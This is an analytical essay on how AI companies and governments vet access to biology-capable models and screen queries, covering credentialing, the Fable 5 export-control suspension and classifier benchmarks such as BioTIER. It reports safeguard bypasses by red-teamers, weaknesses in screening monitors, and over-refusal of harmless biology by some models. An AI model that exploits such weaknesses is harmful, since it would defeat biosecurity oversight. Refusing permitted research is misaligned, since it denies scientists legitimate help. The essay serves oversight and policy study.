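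Customers who are required to report misuse also have a reason not to. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access without a refund, so a customer that reports an incident promptly could lose a tool its researchers rely on, while one that keeps quiet faces that risk only if somebody finds out. OpenAI could reduce this problem by promising more lenient treatment to customers who report their own incidents.

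OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a narrower route, open to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. An existing contract is some evidence that an institution is real, because a newly invented one would have no history as a customer, but it is poor evidence that the institution supervises its laboratories well. Requiring a contract also excludes competent laboratories that buy their software elsewhere.

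Several of Anthropic's forms control access to financial benefits rather than to a less restricted model, so they need more careful interpretation. In August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. The head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution completes a verification form and can then add the lab's other researchers, so Anthropic relies on the lab head to vouch for them. Approving the wrong person would cost Anthropic some subscription revenue but would not unlock anything hazardous, because biologists on the plan were still limited to its Opus models. Its more capable Fable models still blocked professional biology questions.

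Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives researchers free credits. Applications go through a biosecurity assessment, and Anthropic verifies that the researchers it selects are eligible. Successful applicants get no exemption from the usage policy. The assessment may keep Anthropic from funding a dangerous project, but Anthropic points out that anyone can open an account to use its standard models, so a rejected applicant can pay for the same model.

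Verification matters much more when approval changes the safeguards. Anthropic said projects in a rare-disease programme, which took applications until 2 August 2026, might be eligible for exemptions if they were likely to trigger its biology classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, and users can reach it only through trusted access programmes. The stakes are higher still with Mythos 5.1, because someone admitted under false pretences would have the company's strongest model with safeguards designed to permit life-sciences work. In August, Anthropic said it was setting up life-sciences access to this class of model with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. It promised further details but did not say how it had vetted those participants.

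### *Know Your Scientist*

Most of these checks require an applicant to prove something to the AI company. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions do much of this verification. They argue that if a provider can't tell whether an output is dangerous, it should ask whether it trusts the person who requested it. Current ways of screening content are limited. Keyword filters are easy to get around, comparing a new sequence with known pathogens misses any design that resembles none of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it would cause disease.

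Their proposal has three layers, starting with admission. A researcher applies through their own institution, which confirms their identity, role and purpose and vouches for them. The company hosting the model keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this. When deciding which institutions to list, it might consider whether they have a biosafety committee, receive government funding that comes with oversight, or have a good compliance record. The standard would be higher for riskier models, so a model that designs whole genomes would require more than a small protein model. An independent researcher could get access if an institution agreed to sponsor them and take responsibility for their conduct.

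Hosts would also refuse anyone on US government lists of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and restricted foreign entities, along with anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. These rules are clear and would be easy to apply, but they would probably catch few people, because a first-time offender would not be on any list.

The second layer is output screening, in which the host compares generated sequences with those of known pathogens and looks for signs of hazardous functions. Feldman and colleagues know these are the same imperfect methods they criticise. They would use a match to prompt a question instead of an automatic refusal, and the answer would depend on the user's stated purpose. If someone developing influenza vaccines generated something similar to a viral protein, a reviewer would confirm the purpose and let the work continue. The same output from someone who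 had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer investigation.

The third layer tracks users' behaviour over months. Repeated flags, unusual access patterns and growing differences between declared research and actual use would add up until they triggered a review. A person, not software, would decide whether to suspend the account. Users who broke the rules would lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouched for such users could lose access for all its users.

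Comparing a user's activity with their declared purpose is the best idea in the paper, because it makes an otherwise ambiguous signal useful. It works against users who are careless or whose plans change. It works much less well against someone who declares a purpose close to the intended misuse, because there is then no mismatch to find. A vague declaration has the same effect, since very little in virology would contradict a purpose like "viral protein engineering". For this check to work, hosts therefore need to require specific project descriptions when they admit users, as Carter and Butchello ask at level 4.

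Institutional vouching has a similar limit. Universities know their researchers better than an AI company does, as Feldman and colleagues say, and a supervisor may notice when someone's work becomes unusual. But according to Leong, the people Anthropic caught asking for worrying help included scientists and state-backed research groups. Many of them could presumably have shown a genuine affiliation, and some could have found a superior willing to approve the project. The host can't rely on an endorsement from an institution that itself supports the dangerous work.

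The threat that a whole institution could lose access encourages a university to be careful about whom it endorses. It also creates a larger version of OpenAI's reporting problem, because the university has a reason to handle a suspicious case quietly if hundreds of researchers might lose access when it reports one.

Verification can also go out of date. To show that the burden on researchers would be small, Feldman and colleagues describe a single request to the institution, after which most people would work without interruption. But people change jobs, projects end, and a student's access may outlast the supervision that justified it. Monitoring a user's queries won't reveal that the user has left the university. A host could deal with much of this by requiring users to sign in through an active institutional account and asking the institution to renew each endorsement every year. This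 would make access a little less convenient than Feldman and colleagues promise.

Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme does not cover models that people can download, and that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution. They also concede that a patient insider would be hard to detect, and that hosts would have to learn from experience when a pattern of behaviour deserves review. They leave review times, appeals and the exact criteria for trusting an institution to whoever adopts the scheme. They report no trial of it, so its performance is unknown.

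### Does the banking comparison hold?

Feldman and colleagues modelled the scheme on the rules against money laundering. Banks must verify who is opening an account (known as "know your customer", or KYC) and refuse people under sanctions. They then monitor transactions, have staff review the alerts, and report suspicious activity to the authorities. US banks may also share information about suspected launderers with one another.

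The paper offers little evidence on how well these controls work in banking. Feldman and colleagues say that the controls increase the detection and disruption of illicit finance, but they give no figures for how much laundering banks catch or prevent. They cite guidance on matching controls to risk from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards in this area, but such guidance describes what banks should do and doesn't measure the results. They also observe that payment systems handle enormous volumes despite the checks. This shows that customers can tolerate KYC, which is relevant to whether scientists would accept it, but it doesn't show that KYC stops criminals.

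The comparison with banking holds in one important respect, because a single bank transfer is usually as ambiguous as a single protein design, and knowing the customer makes either easier to interpret. In other respects, the problem is harder in biology.

Banks check customers because the law requires it and regulators can punish them if they don't. Feldman and colleagues want AI hosts to start checking applicants voluntarily, through their terms of service. They describe the research institution as the equivalent of a bank's compliance officer, but a compliance officer works for the bank. A university would be vouching for its own staff to an outside company, and it would have an interest in getting them access.

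The two crimes also differ in how often the offender risks being caught. A laundering operation needs accounts for as long as the money keeps coming, which gives a bank many chances to notice. Someone seeking help with a pathogen may need only a few good answers, and could get them before a pattern emerges. A bank's controls can miss many launderers and still be worthwhile because they make crime slower and more expensive, but missing one person who goes on to cause an epidemic would be a far more serious failure. The check at admission therefore matters more in biology than in banking, even though it is the part with the least evidence behind it.

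The paper also describes a closer precedent, the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, appoint a responsible official and control who can reach the material. The institution decides which of its people get access, but only after the Department of Justice completes a security risk assessment of each person. So the institution vouches for the researcher's work, and the government checks facts that a university may be unable to see. The voluntary version of *Know Your Scientist* also relies on institutions to vouch for researchers, but the only government element it keeps is the public exclusion lists. Feldman and colleagues do suggest federal vetting for users of the riskiest models, but acknowledge that it would be the hardest option to set up.

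### Measuring how often false applicants get in

The direct way to test credentialing is to submit false applications and count how many the provider approves. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports such a test in its descriptions of these programmes, and neither gives the share of applications it rejects. Rejection rates alone would be weak evidence of how well verification works, because the rejected applicants could be impostors or honest researchers with incomplete paperwork.

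An outside tester working with the company's senior management could test verification by submitting fictitious applications of varying plausibility without warning the staff who review them. The tester would record each decision and which check led to it. Some real researchers should apply at the same time, because a programme could catch every impostor by rejecting everyone. To avoid any danger, the tester could end the exercise at approval, before anyone uses the model.

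A small test could make verification look more reliable than it is. If a provider rejected all ten false applicants, its true rate of approving them could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 rejections out of 30, the upper limit would be about 10%. To show that fewer than 1% of false applicants succeed, a tester would need roughly 300 consecutive rejections. Few programmes could accommodate that many, so a record of which checks caught the false applicants may be more useful than the overall score. If a phone call to the institution exposed most of them and the document review exposed none, the provider would know to assign more staff to phone calls.

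### Repeated applications and shared rejections

The approval rate for false applications has to be very low because an impostor can apply more than once. If one false application succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The figures here and in the rest of this section are illustrative, since nobody has published the real value of p for an AI access programme.

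| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |

An impostor who can apply ten times will probably get past a check that stops nine impostors in ten. To keep the chance of that to 10%, the provider would have to stop about 99 in 100.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make the overall chance of success lower or higher than if they were. If providers would either all accept a particular false story or all reject it, ten attempts are no better than one, and the chance stays at 10%. But an applicant may also learn from each rejection. If the chance of success starts at 10% and rises by five percentage points with every attempt, the applicant has a 68% chance of succeeding within five attempts, compared with 41% without any learning. Providers who give detailed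 reasons for a rejection help both honest applicants and impostors correct their mistakes.

Few companies currently offer restricted biology models, which limits how many places one person can apply. Applicants get more attempts if a provider lets them reapply after a rejection, or if they can return under another name.

Providers could reduce the number of useful attempts by sharing information. Feldman and colleagues propose a common exclusion list, so that a person or institution that loses access on one platform can't simply move to another. They note that the US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for data sharing among DNA suppliers. But the list they describe would contain users whose access a platform had revoked for misuse, not applicants whom a provider had rejected, so the 65% in the example would not change.

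Suppose providers also shared rejections. If every later provider recognised a rejected applicant and turned them away, only the first attempt would count, and the chance of success over ten attempts would fall from 65% to 10%. If later providers recognised the applicant four times in five, the chance would be 25%, and if they did so half the time, it would be 43%. The benefit therefore depends on how well providers establish identity. An impostor can avoid a list that contains only names and email addresses by using new ones. A verified identity document is harder to replace, and an institution's record is harder still to rebuild.

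Sharing rejections between providers also spreads mistakes. Suppose each of three providers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest scientist from a little-known institute. If they decide independently, the chance that all three reject her is 0.8%. If the other two automatically follow the first provider's rejection, the chance is 20%, or 25 times as high. Most of the people wrongly shut out this way would be researchers who lack the usual marks of legitimacy.

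Providers could get much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by treating a shared rejection as a reason to look more closely. The entry would need to record why the first provider rejected the applicant. A forged document should count heavily everywhere, while a missing grant letter, or a project that didn't fit one company's programme, should count for very little. The scientist would also need a way to see and correct the entry. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each provider.

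## Who decides on access: developers, custodians and governments

Companies run most current access programmes, so a scientist whom a company wrongly rejects usually has nobody else to ask. A government or an independent body with no commercial interest could decide instead. The best example of an independent custodian is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which controls access to sensitive data behind a Microsoft study. The clearest case of government control came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models.

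| | Developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Custodian (IBBIS) | Government (US Commerce Department, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The company | Microsoft, with IBBIS | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who sees the applications | Company staff | A committee of biosecurity experts | The department, which approved a list of organisations |
| Who hears appeals | The company | No separate body described | The department, in talks with Anthropic |
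| Who checks the gatekeeper | Outside testers, for safeguards only | No outside auditor described | Congress, after the event |

### Developers

A company loses sales when it turns customers away. It also has a strong interest in preventing a disaster, which would ruin its reputation and invite regulation. But sales bring in revenue every month, while a disaster is unlikely in any given year and would mostly hurt other people. The pressure to sell may be particularly strong now, as Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing and is racing OpenAI to list first (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

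Customers also push for looser controls. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it said the new model addressed their complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. The last two are safety measures. Loosening them may have been right, since the earlier safeguards blocked a lot of ordinary biology, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the decision was based on evidence and how much on lost sales.

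The main argument for letting developers decide on access is that they can act faster than governments. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order that would have set up government reviews of powerful models before release. About a week later OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense anyway. In *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, Buntz (2026) observed that the company was setting its own terms. One early user, the vaccine funder CEPI, was using GPT-Rosalind in its work against an Ebola strain with no licensed vaccine. Waiting for the federal government to settle its rules would have delayed that work.

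David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, opposes a licensing system for a different reason. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he thinks it would lead to "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. That is a real danger, but letting each company write its own rules doesn't avoid it, because the company then controls them completely.

Outsiders have examined some of this work. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations try to break its safeguards. SecureBio ran similar tests on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In all of these tests, the testers checked whether a user could get dangerous help from the model but not whether the company was admitting the right people, so a programme could pass every test and still approve a front company.

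The tests are also a weak check on developers because they depend on the developer's cooperation. The AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had worked closely with Anthropic on earlier models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but the institute loses the chance to get them fixed before launch.

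### An independent custodian

The material IBBIS controls comes from Microsoft's 2025 paper in *Science* on AI-designed toxins and the screening of DNA orders. Other scientists need the material to check the findings and repair the screening software.

A researcher applies to IBBIS for access, stating their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert biosecurity committee then reviews the request, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The application resembles those used by AI companies, but the reviewers have no sales targets and have the biosecurity expertise that most developers lack.

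Microsoft argues that this arrangement limits the spread of dangerous information while letting research continue. Whether it succeeds depends on the committee's decisions. The number of applications, the number refused and the reasons for refusal would show whether the committee does more than confirm that applicants have university jobs. Planted false applications, like those described in the previous section, would be an even better test.

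The IBBIS model would be harder to apply to a popular AI system than to one paper's data, where a committee can read every request. If an AI company received 1,000 applications a month and each took two hours to review, the custodian would need about a dozen full-time experts. If AI companies paid for them, the custodian would lose some of its independence. A company may also replace its AI model every few months, whereas a dataset changes little after publication, so the committee would have to keep reconsidering what each tier should allow.

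But a custodian could help decide on access without running the model. An AI company could keep the model on its own servers and let an independent committee decide only the difficult applications, or hear appeals from people the company had rejected. This would need far fewer reviewers, and it would give an honest scientist from an unfamiliar institute a second opinion from someone with no stake in the first decision.

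### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like their 5.1 successors, they were one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went to a small number of partners for defensive cyber security. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

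The government learned of the report. An administration official told Axios that it had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

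Lutnick used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. US rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French scientist in Boston as well as one in Paris, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

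The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A company that had recorded its users' nationality might have kept its American customers, but the public had signed up without any such check. A government that wants to restrict access by a personal characteristic needs the provider to have verified that characteristic beforehand.

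Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later found in tests that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but more than 80 cyber security executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The government did not publish evidence that would settle the matter.

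Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

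In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop others.

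In this episode, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a product within hours, over the company's objections, which no custodian could have done. It could also draw on intelligence about foreign militaries that Anthropic didn't have. If a biology model gave real help to weapon makers, the power to force a withdrawal could matter more than any access tier.

But the decision involved very little process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to. Commerce had sent a private notice to a single company, and such notices don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of transparent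 rules that apply to everyone. S&P Global (2026) reported that some Republicans also questioned how the bureau was using its resources.

The legal basis is uncertain too. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access, which is how nearly everyone uses these models. If they are right, Anthropic had grounds to challenge the order in court, but it chose to negotiate, and its staff met officials almost every day. Its customers had no such opportunity, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

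Nationality is also a poor guide to who might make a biological weapon. The order would have excluded a Canadian vaccine researcher working in the United States but allowed access to an American with violent intentions. Lutnick was worried about foreign intelligence services. Nationality is more relevant to that threat, though a foreign service could still recruit an American. A government controlling access to biology models would do better to assess the institution, the person and the project.

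Anthropic wants a transparent and fair legal process, based on technical facts, through which the government could block unsafe releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would give officials a better basis for deciding when to act. But on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, so officials should have a say in how the criteria are weighted.

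### Governments in the biology programmes

The US government also has a role in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic set up for life-sciences access to Mythos 5.1. The programme was at first open only to selected US organisations by invitation, R&D World reported. Life scientists can now apply to it for access to the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

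This is an improvement for researchers. An invitation-only programme has no rejected applicants, so it has no appeals or rejection rate, and scientists who are not invited never learn why.

The government's "partnership" in the programme could mean that officials advise on the criteria, check names against intelligence records or veto applicants. Checking names would be especially useful because it could expose a front institution whose paperwork looks fine. If officials could veto applicants, an applicant would need a way to appeal to the government as well as to Anthropic.

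The UK has invested in becoming a well-informed user of AI. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits. Both companies will give the lab trusted access to their models. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

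According to Hindustan Times, one of the lab's two key objectives is to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But the announcement gives the lab no power to approve users or inspect companies' programmes. The lab could still learn a lot about how trusted access works, because its scientists will go through the process themselves. However, it would be poorly placed to audit OpenAI and Anthropic while relying on their models and credits.

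The AI Security Institute is a more natural auditor, and it received extra funding in the same announcement. There too, the government and the companies are close. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the new lab from Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister who now leads international affairs at Anthropic.

Governments may also lack the capacity to control access. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, said she is kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with the institutions that have to respond. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that most governments have no review system for AI like those they use for drugs or cars.

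### What the law requires

US federal law has no general rule requiring AI companies to vet their users or log their queries. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The framework is less voluntary than it looks, because Kessler warned that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't optimal.

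The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. They can choose how to do this, so a company may vet its users but doesn't have to. The Act's specific logging rules apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, which could include many biological AI tools.

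California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't require them to vet users, but the state can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework. If a company voluntarily includes user vetting in its framework, California can therefore enforce that promise, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

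Much of the vetting and logging therefore depends on company policy. For example, Anthropic required customers to accept 30-day data retention with Fable 5 because it wanted to study attempts to bypass the safeguards.

The law is stricter about physical materials, such as the pathogens that the Federal Select Agent Program covers, but less strict about synthetic DNA. A 2024 White House framework required researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened both sequences and customers. It did not bind suppliers that sold to other customers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

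In a letter, AI companies and scientists urged Congress to go further and require all DNA suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and keep records. The signatories included OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Congress had not passed such a law by late October 2026, Hindustan Times reported. Even if it does, companies whose AI models design DNA sequences may still have no legal duty to verify their own customers.

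## How queries and outputs are screened as they arrive

Vetting determines who may use a model, but the provider still has to check what users do with it. The large chatbot companies do this automatically during each exchange. Screening is considerably harder for a biological AI tool, because the check has to judge a sequence rather than interpret ordinary language.

### Two stages for a language model

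A good safety classifier is usually a language model itself, so running one on every message is expensive, and nearly all messages are harmless. Developers save money by running a cheap classifier on every message and a stronger one only on the messages the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

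Suppose the hospital microbiologist asks Claude how to remove human cells from a clinical sample. As Claude starts to answer, a "linear probe" combines the numbers that Claude computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word) into a running score for harm. Claude computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one alarming word in a harmless answer doesn't trigger it.

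If the score stays low, the microbiologist gets her answer and no other classifier checks it. This happened with about 94.5% of traffic. If the score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the question and answer together. The system averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's, and stops the answer if the average is too high.

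Anthropic's 2025 design had one classifier for questions and another for answers. Some dangerous answers look harmless when read without the question. When Anthropic switched to a single classifier that read both, testers found serious ways past the screening about half as often.

OpenAI's first stage is a fast classifier that only checks whether a conversation is about biology, chemistry or cyber security, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If it is, a reasoning model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause the answer on the user's screen until a separate check has finished. A topic filter should miss fewer dangerous questions than a harm filter, because it only has to recognise the subject. But it does very little to protect the microbiologist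 from being wrongly blocked, because nearly everything she asks at work is about biology and goes on to the second stage.

A probe can also settle the cases that are clearly harmless or clearly harmful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the language model, which takes more compute, checks only the cases that the probe scores between two thresholds. A wider band uses more compute, but a narrow one risks leaving the probe's errors outside it, where the second stage can't correct them. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) measured this on a set of disguised prompts. With a narrow band, the first stage sent only 6% of them to the second, because it misclassified many of the others with high confidence. Widening the band until 55% were sent on raised the system's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, by 33 points on a 100-point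 scale.

A screening system can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier fires on Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which knows less biology. A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a weaker one, so the company can use a more sensitive classifier. This protects against misuse only while the fallback model is much weaker in biology.

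### How accurate the screens are

Recall and the false positive rate are informative only when reported together, at the same threshold, because a classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall. Few developers report them this way.

Anthropic's false positive figures are stronger than the rest of its evidence. By early September 2025, the company had applied real-time classifiers only to its Claude Opus 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The first published version refused 0.38% of real traffic, while the newer two-stage system flagged 0.05% in a month-long trial that began on 1 December 2025. Almost all traffic is harmless, so 0.05% is effectively an upper limit on the false positive rate per query. The two-stage design accounts for less of the drop than these figures suggest, because Cunningham and colleagues'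 own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

The evidence on what the system misses comes from paid testers, who made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to get answers to eight dangerous questions. They found one serious bypass, meaning a technique that worked on more than five of the questions and gave at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nobody found one that worked on all eight. Testers found 13 serious bypasses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. The new system is probably better, but the number of bypasses is small. At the old rate, testers would still have found one bypass or none about 12% of the time.

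The paper's closest figure to recall is for the probe alone. About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 saved attacks succeeded at a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. This doesn't mean recall was 98.6%, because some of the attacks might have failed without any classifier. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did, which is a drawback for the users most affected by such screening.

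Developers often report fewer false alarms without reporting recall, the share of harmful requests their classifiers catch. In a passage about cyber security filters in *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi relays Anthropic's claim that its classifiers would trigger 85% less often with that model. On a test called FrontierBench, triggers fell from 42% to 5%. Either a more precise classifier or a more lenient one could produce that drop.

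OpenAI publishes figures for how often its models respond safely without any classifier. SecureBio has tested the same models with safeguards on, using its BioTIER questions.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, model alone: safe response to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI, model alone: safe response to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI, model alone: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
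| SecureBio, safeguards on: dangerous requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio, safeguards on: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

In both sets of results, Astra refuses more dangerous requests and slightly more harmless ones. But it refuses nearly all of OpenAI's severe requests and misses about one in six of SecureBio's, even with extra safeguards. The most likely reason is that the two organisations count different requests as dangerous, which changes the measured recall. SecureBio wants models to refuse some dual-use questions from the public that OpenAI may be content to answer.

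OpenAI also tests its monitoring system directly on cases that include borderline conversations from real traffic and examples from its investigators. Hard cases help find weaknesses, but the error rate on them can't be used to estimate the error rate on ordinary traffic.

### BioTIER

SecureBio published BioTIER in July 2026 to test both kinds of error with the same set of prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review.

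| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The most dangerous topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, except vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
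| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including high-level questions about risky topics | Everyone |

The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Three smaller models then voted on whether each response contained what the user asked for. The team counted a block by a company's filter as a refusal, so the scores reflect the whole system a customer uses, not just the model.

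The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the prompts in the two dangerous sets. OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1%, the most of any open-weight model. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the smallest share. Its wrong refusals were concentrated in the 10 of 24 harmless topics deliberately chosen to be close to the boundary with dangerous ones, so they affect ordinary biologists less than the overall figure suggests. Many legitimate virologists, however, work close to that boundary.

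A high overall refusal rate can also hide a topic on which a model refuses few prompts. A single topic, which SecureBio keeps secret, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious Claude models answered. They answered up to 83% of the prompts on that topic, so a model with an overall refusal rate of about 95% could refuse fewer than 20% of them. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on the topic.

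Scores also changed within weeks. When SecureBio retested four models on 2 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 had stayed the same, at about 95%. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals now came from a filter outside the model, and it still answered almost every harmless prompt. By this measure, Google made a large improvement without inconveniencing many legitimate users. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes the changes as a sign that companies adjust their safeguards after release. A figure in a system card may therefore be out of date by the time anyone relies on it.

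*BioTIER* counts a wrong answer to a dangerous question the same as a useful one, so it measures access to information rather than how much the information would help. It also uses single questions with no attempt to get around the safeguards. A determined person would probably get more answers than the scores indicate, if only by switching to a model that refuses less. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.2% of the dangerous prompts in at least four of its ten attempts.

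### When the output is a sequence

For a protein or DNA model, the usual screen compares each output with a database of known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches. This catches copies and near relatives but can miss a design that does the same job with a very different sequence. Chan and colleagues give the example of lysozymes, enzymes that attack bacterial cell walls. Some designed by the model ProGen worked about as well as natural ones while sharing as little as 31% of their sequence with them.

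A host could lower the similarity threshold for flagging a protein, but it would then flag many harmless proteins that are related to dangerous ones. This would hinder vaccine designers most, because a vaccine often contains a protein from the pathogen itself.

The alternative is to predict what a sequence does. A host can predict the shape a protein will fold into and compare it with the shapes of known toxins, or train a model to predict the protein's function directly. Neither method can yet reliably determine whether a new design is dangerous. A test OpenAI ran for a different purpose gives some idea of the difficulty. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra laboratory measurements for about half of 411 small variants of SHP2, a well-studied human protein, and asked it to predict the rest. The predictions explained about 40% of the variation. A model built for the task might do better, but someone screening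 a truly new protein would have no measurements to start from.

Someone who wants to misuse the design can't be sure it works either. But they can make it and test it, while the host has to decide from the sequence alone.

Even a correct prediction about one protein doesn't show whether a pathogen could cause great harm. Chan and colleagues point out that such a pathogen would probably need several further traits, such as replicating efficiently in its host, spreading and evading the immune system. Novelty alone doesn't indicate danger either, since scientists usually use design tools to produce something new. A host that flagged every design without a match would flag much of its customers' best work, but passing them all would miss the dangerous designs that AI makes newly possible.

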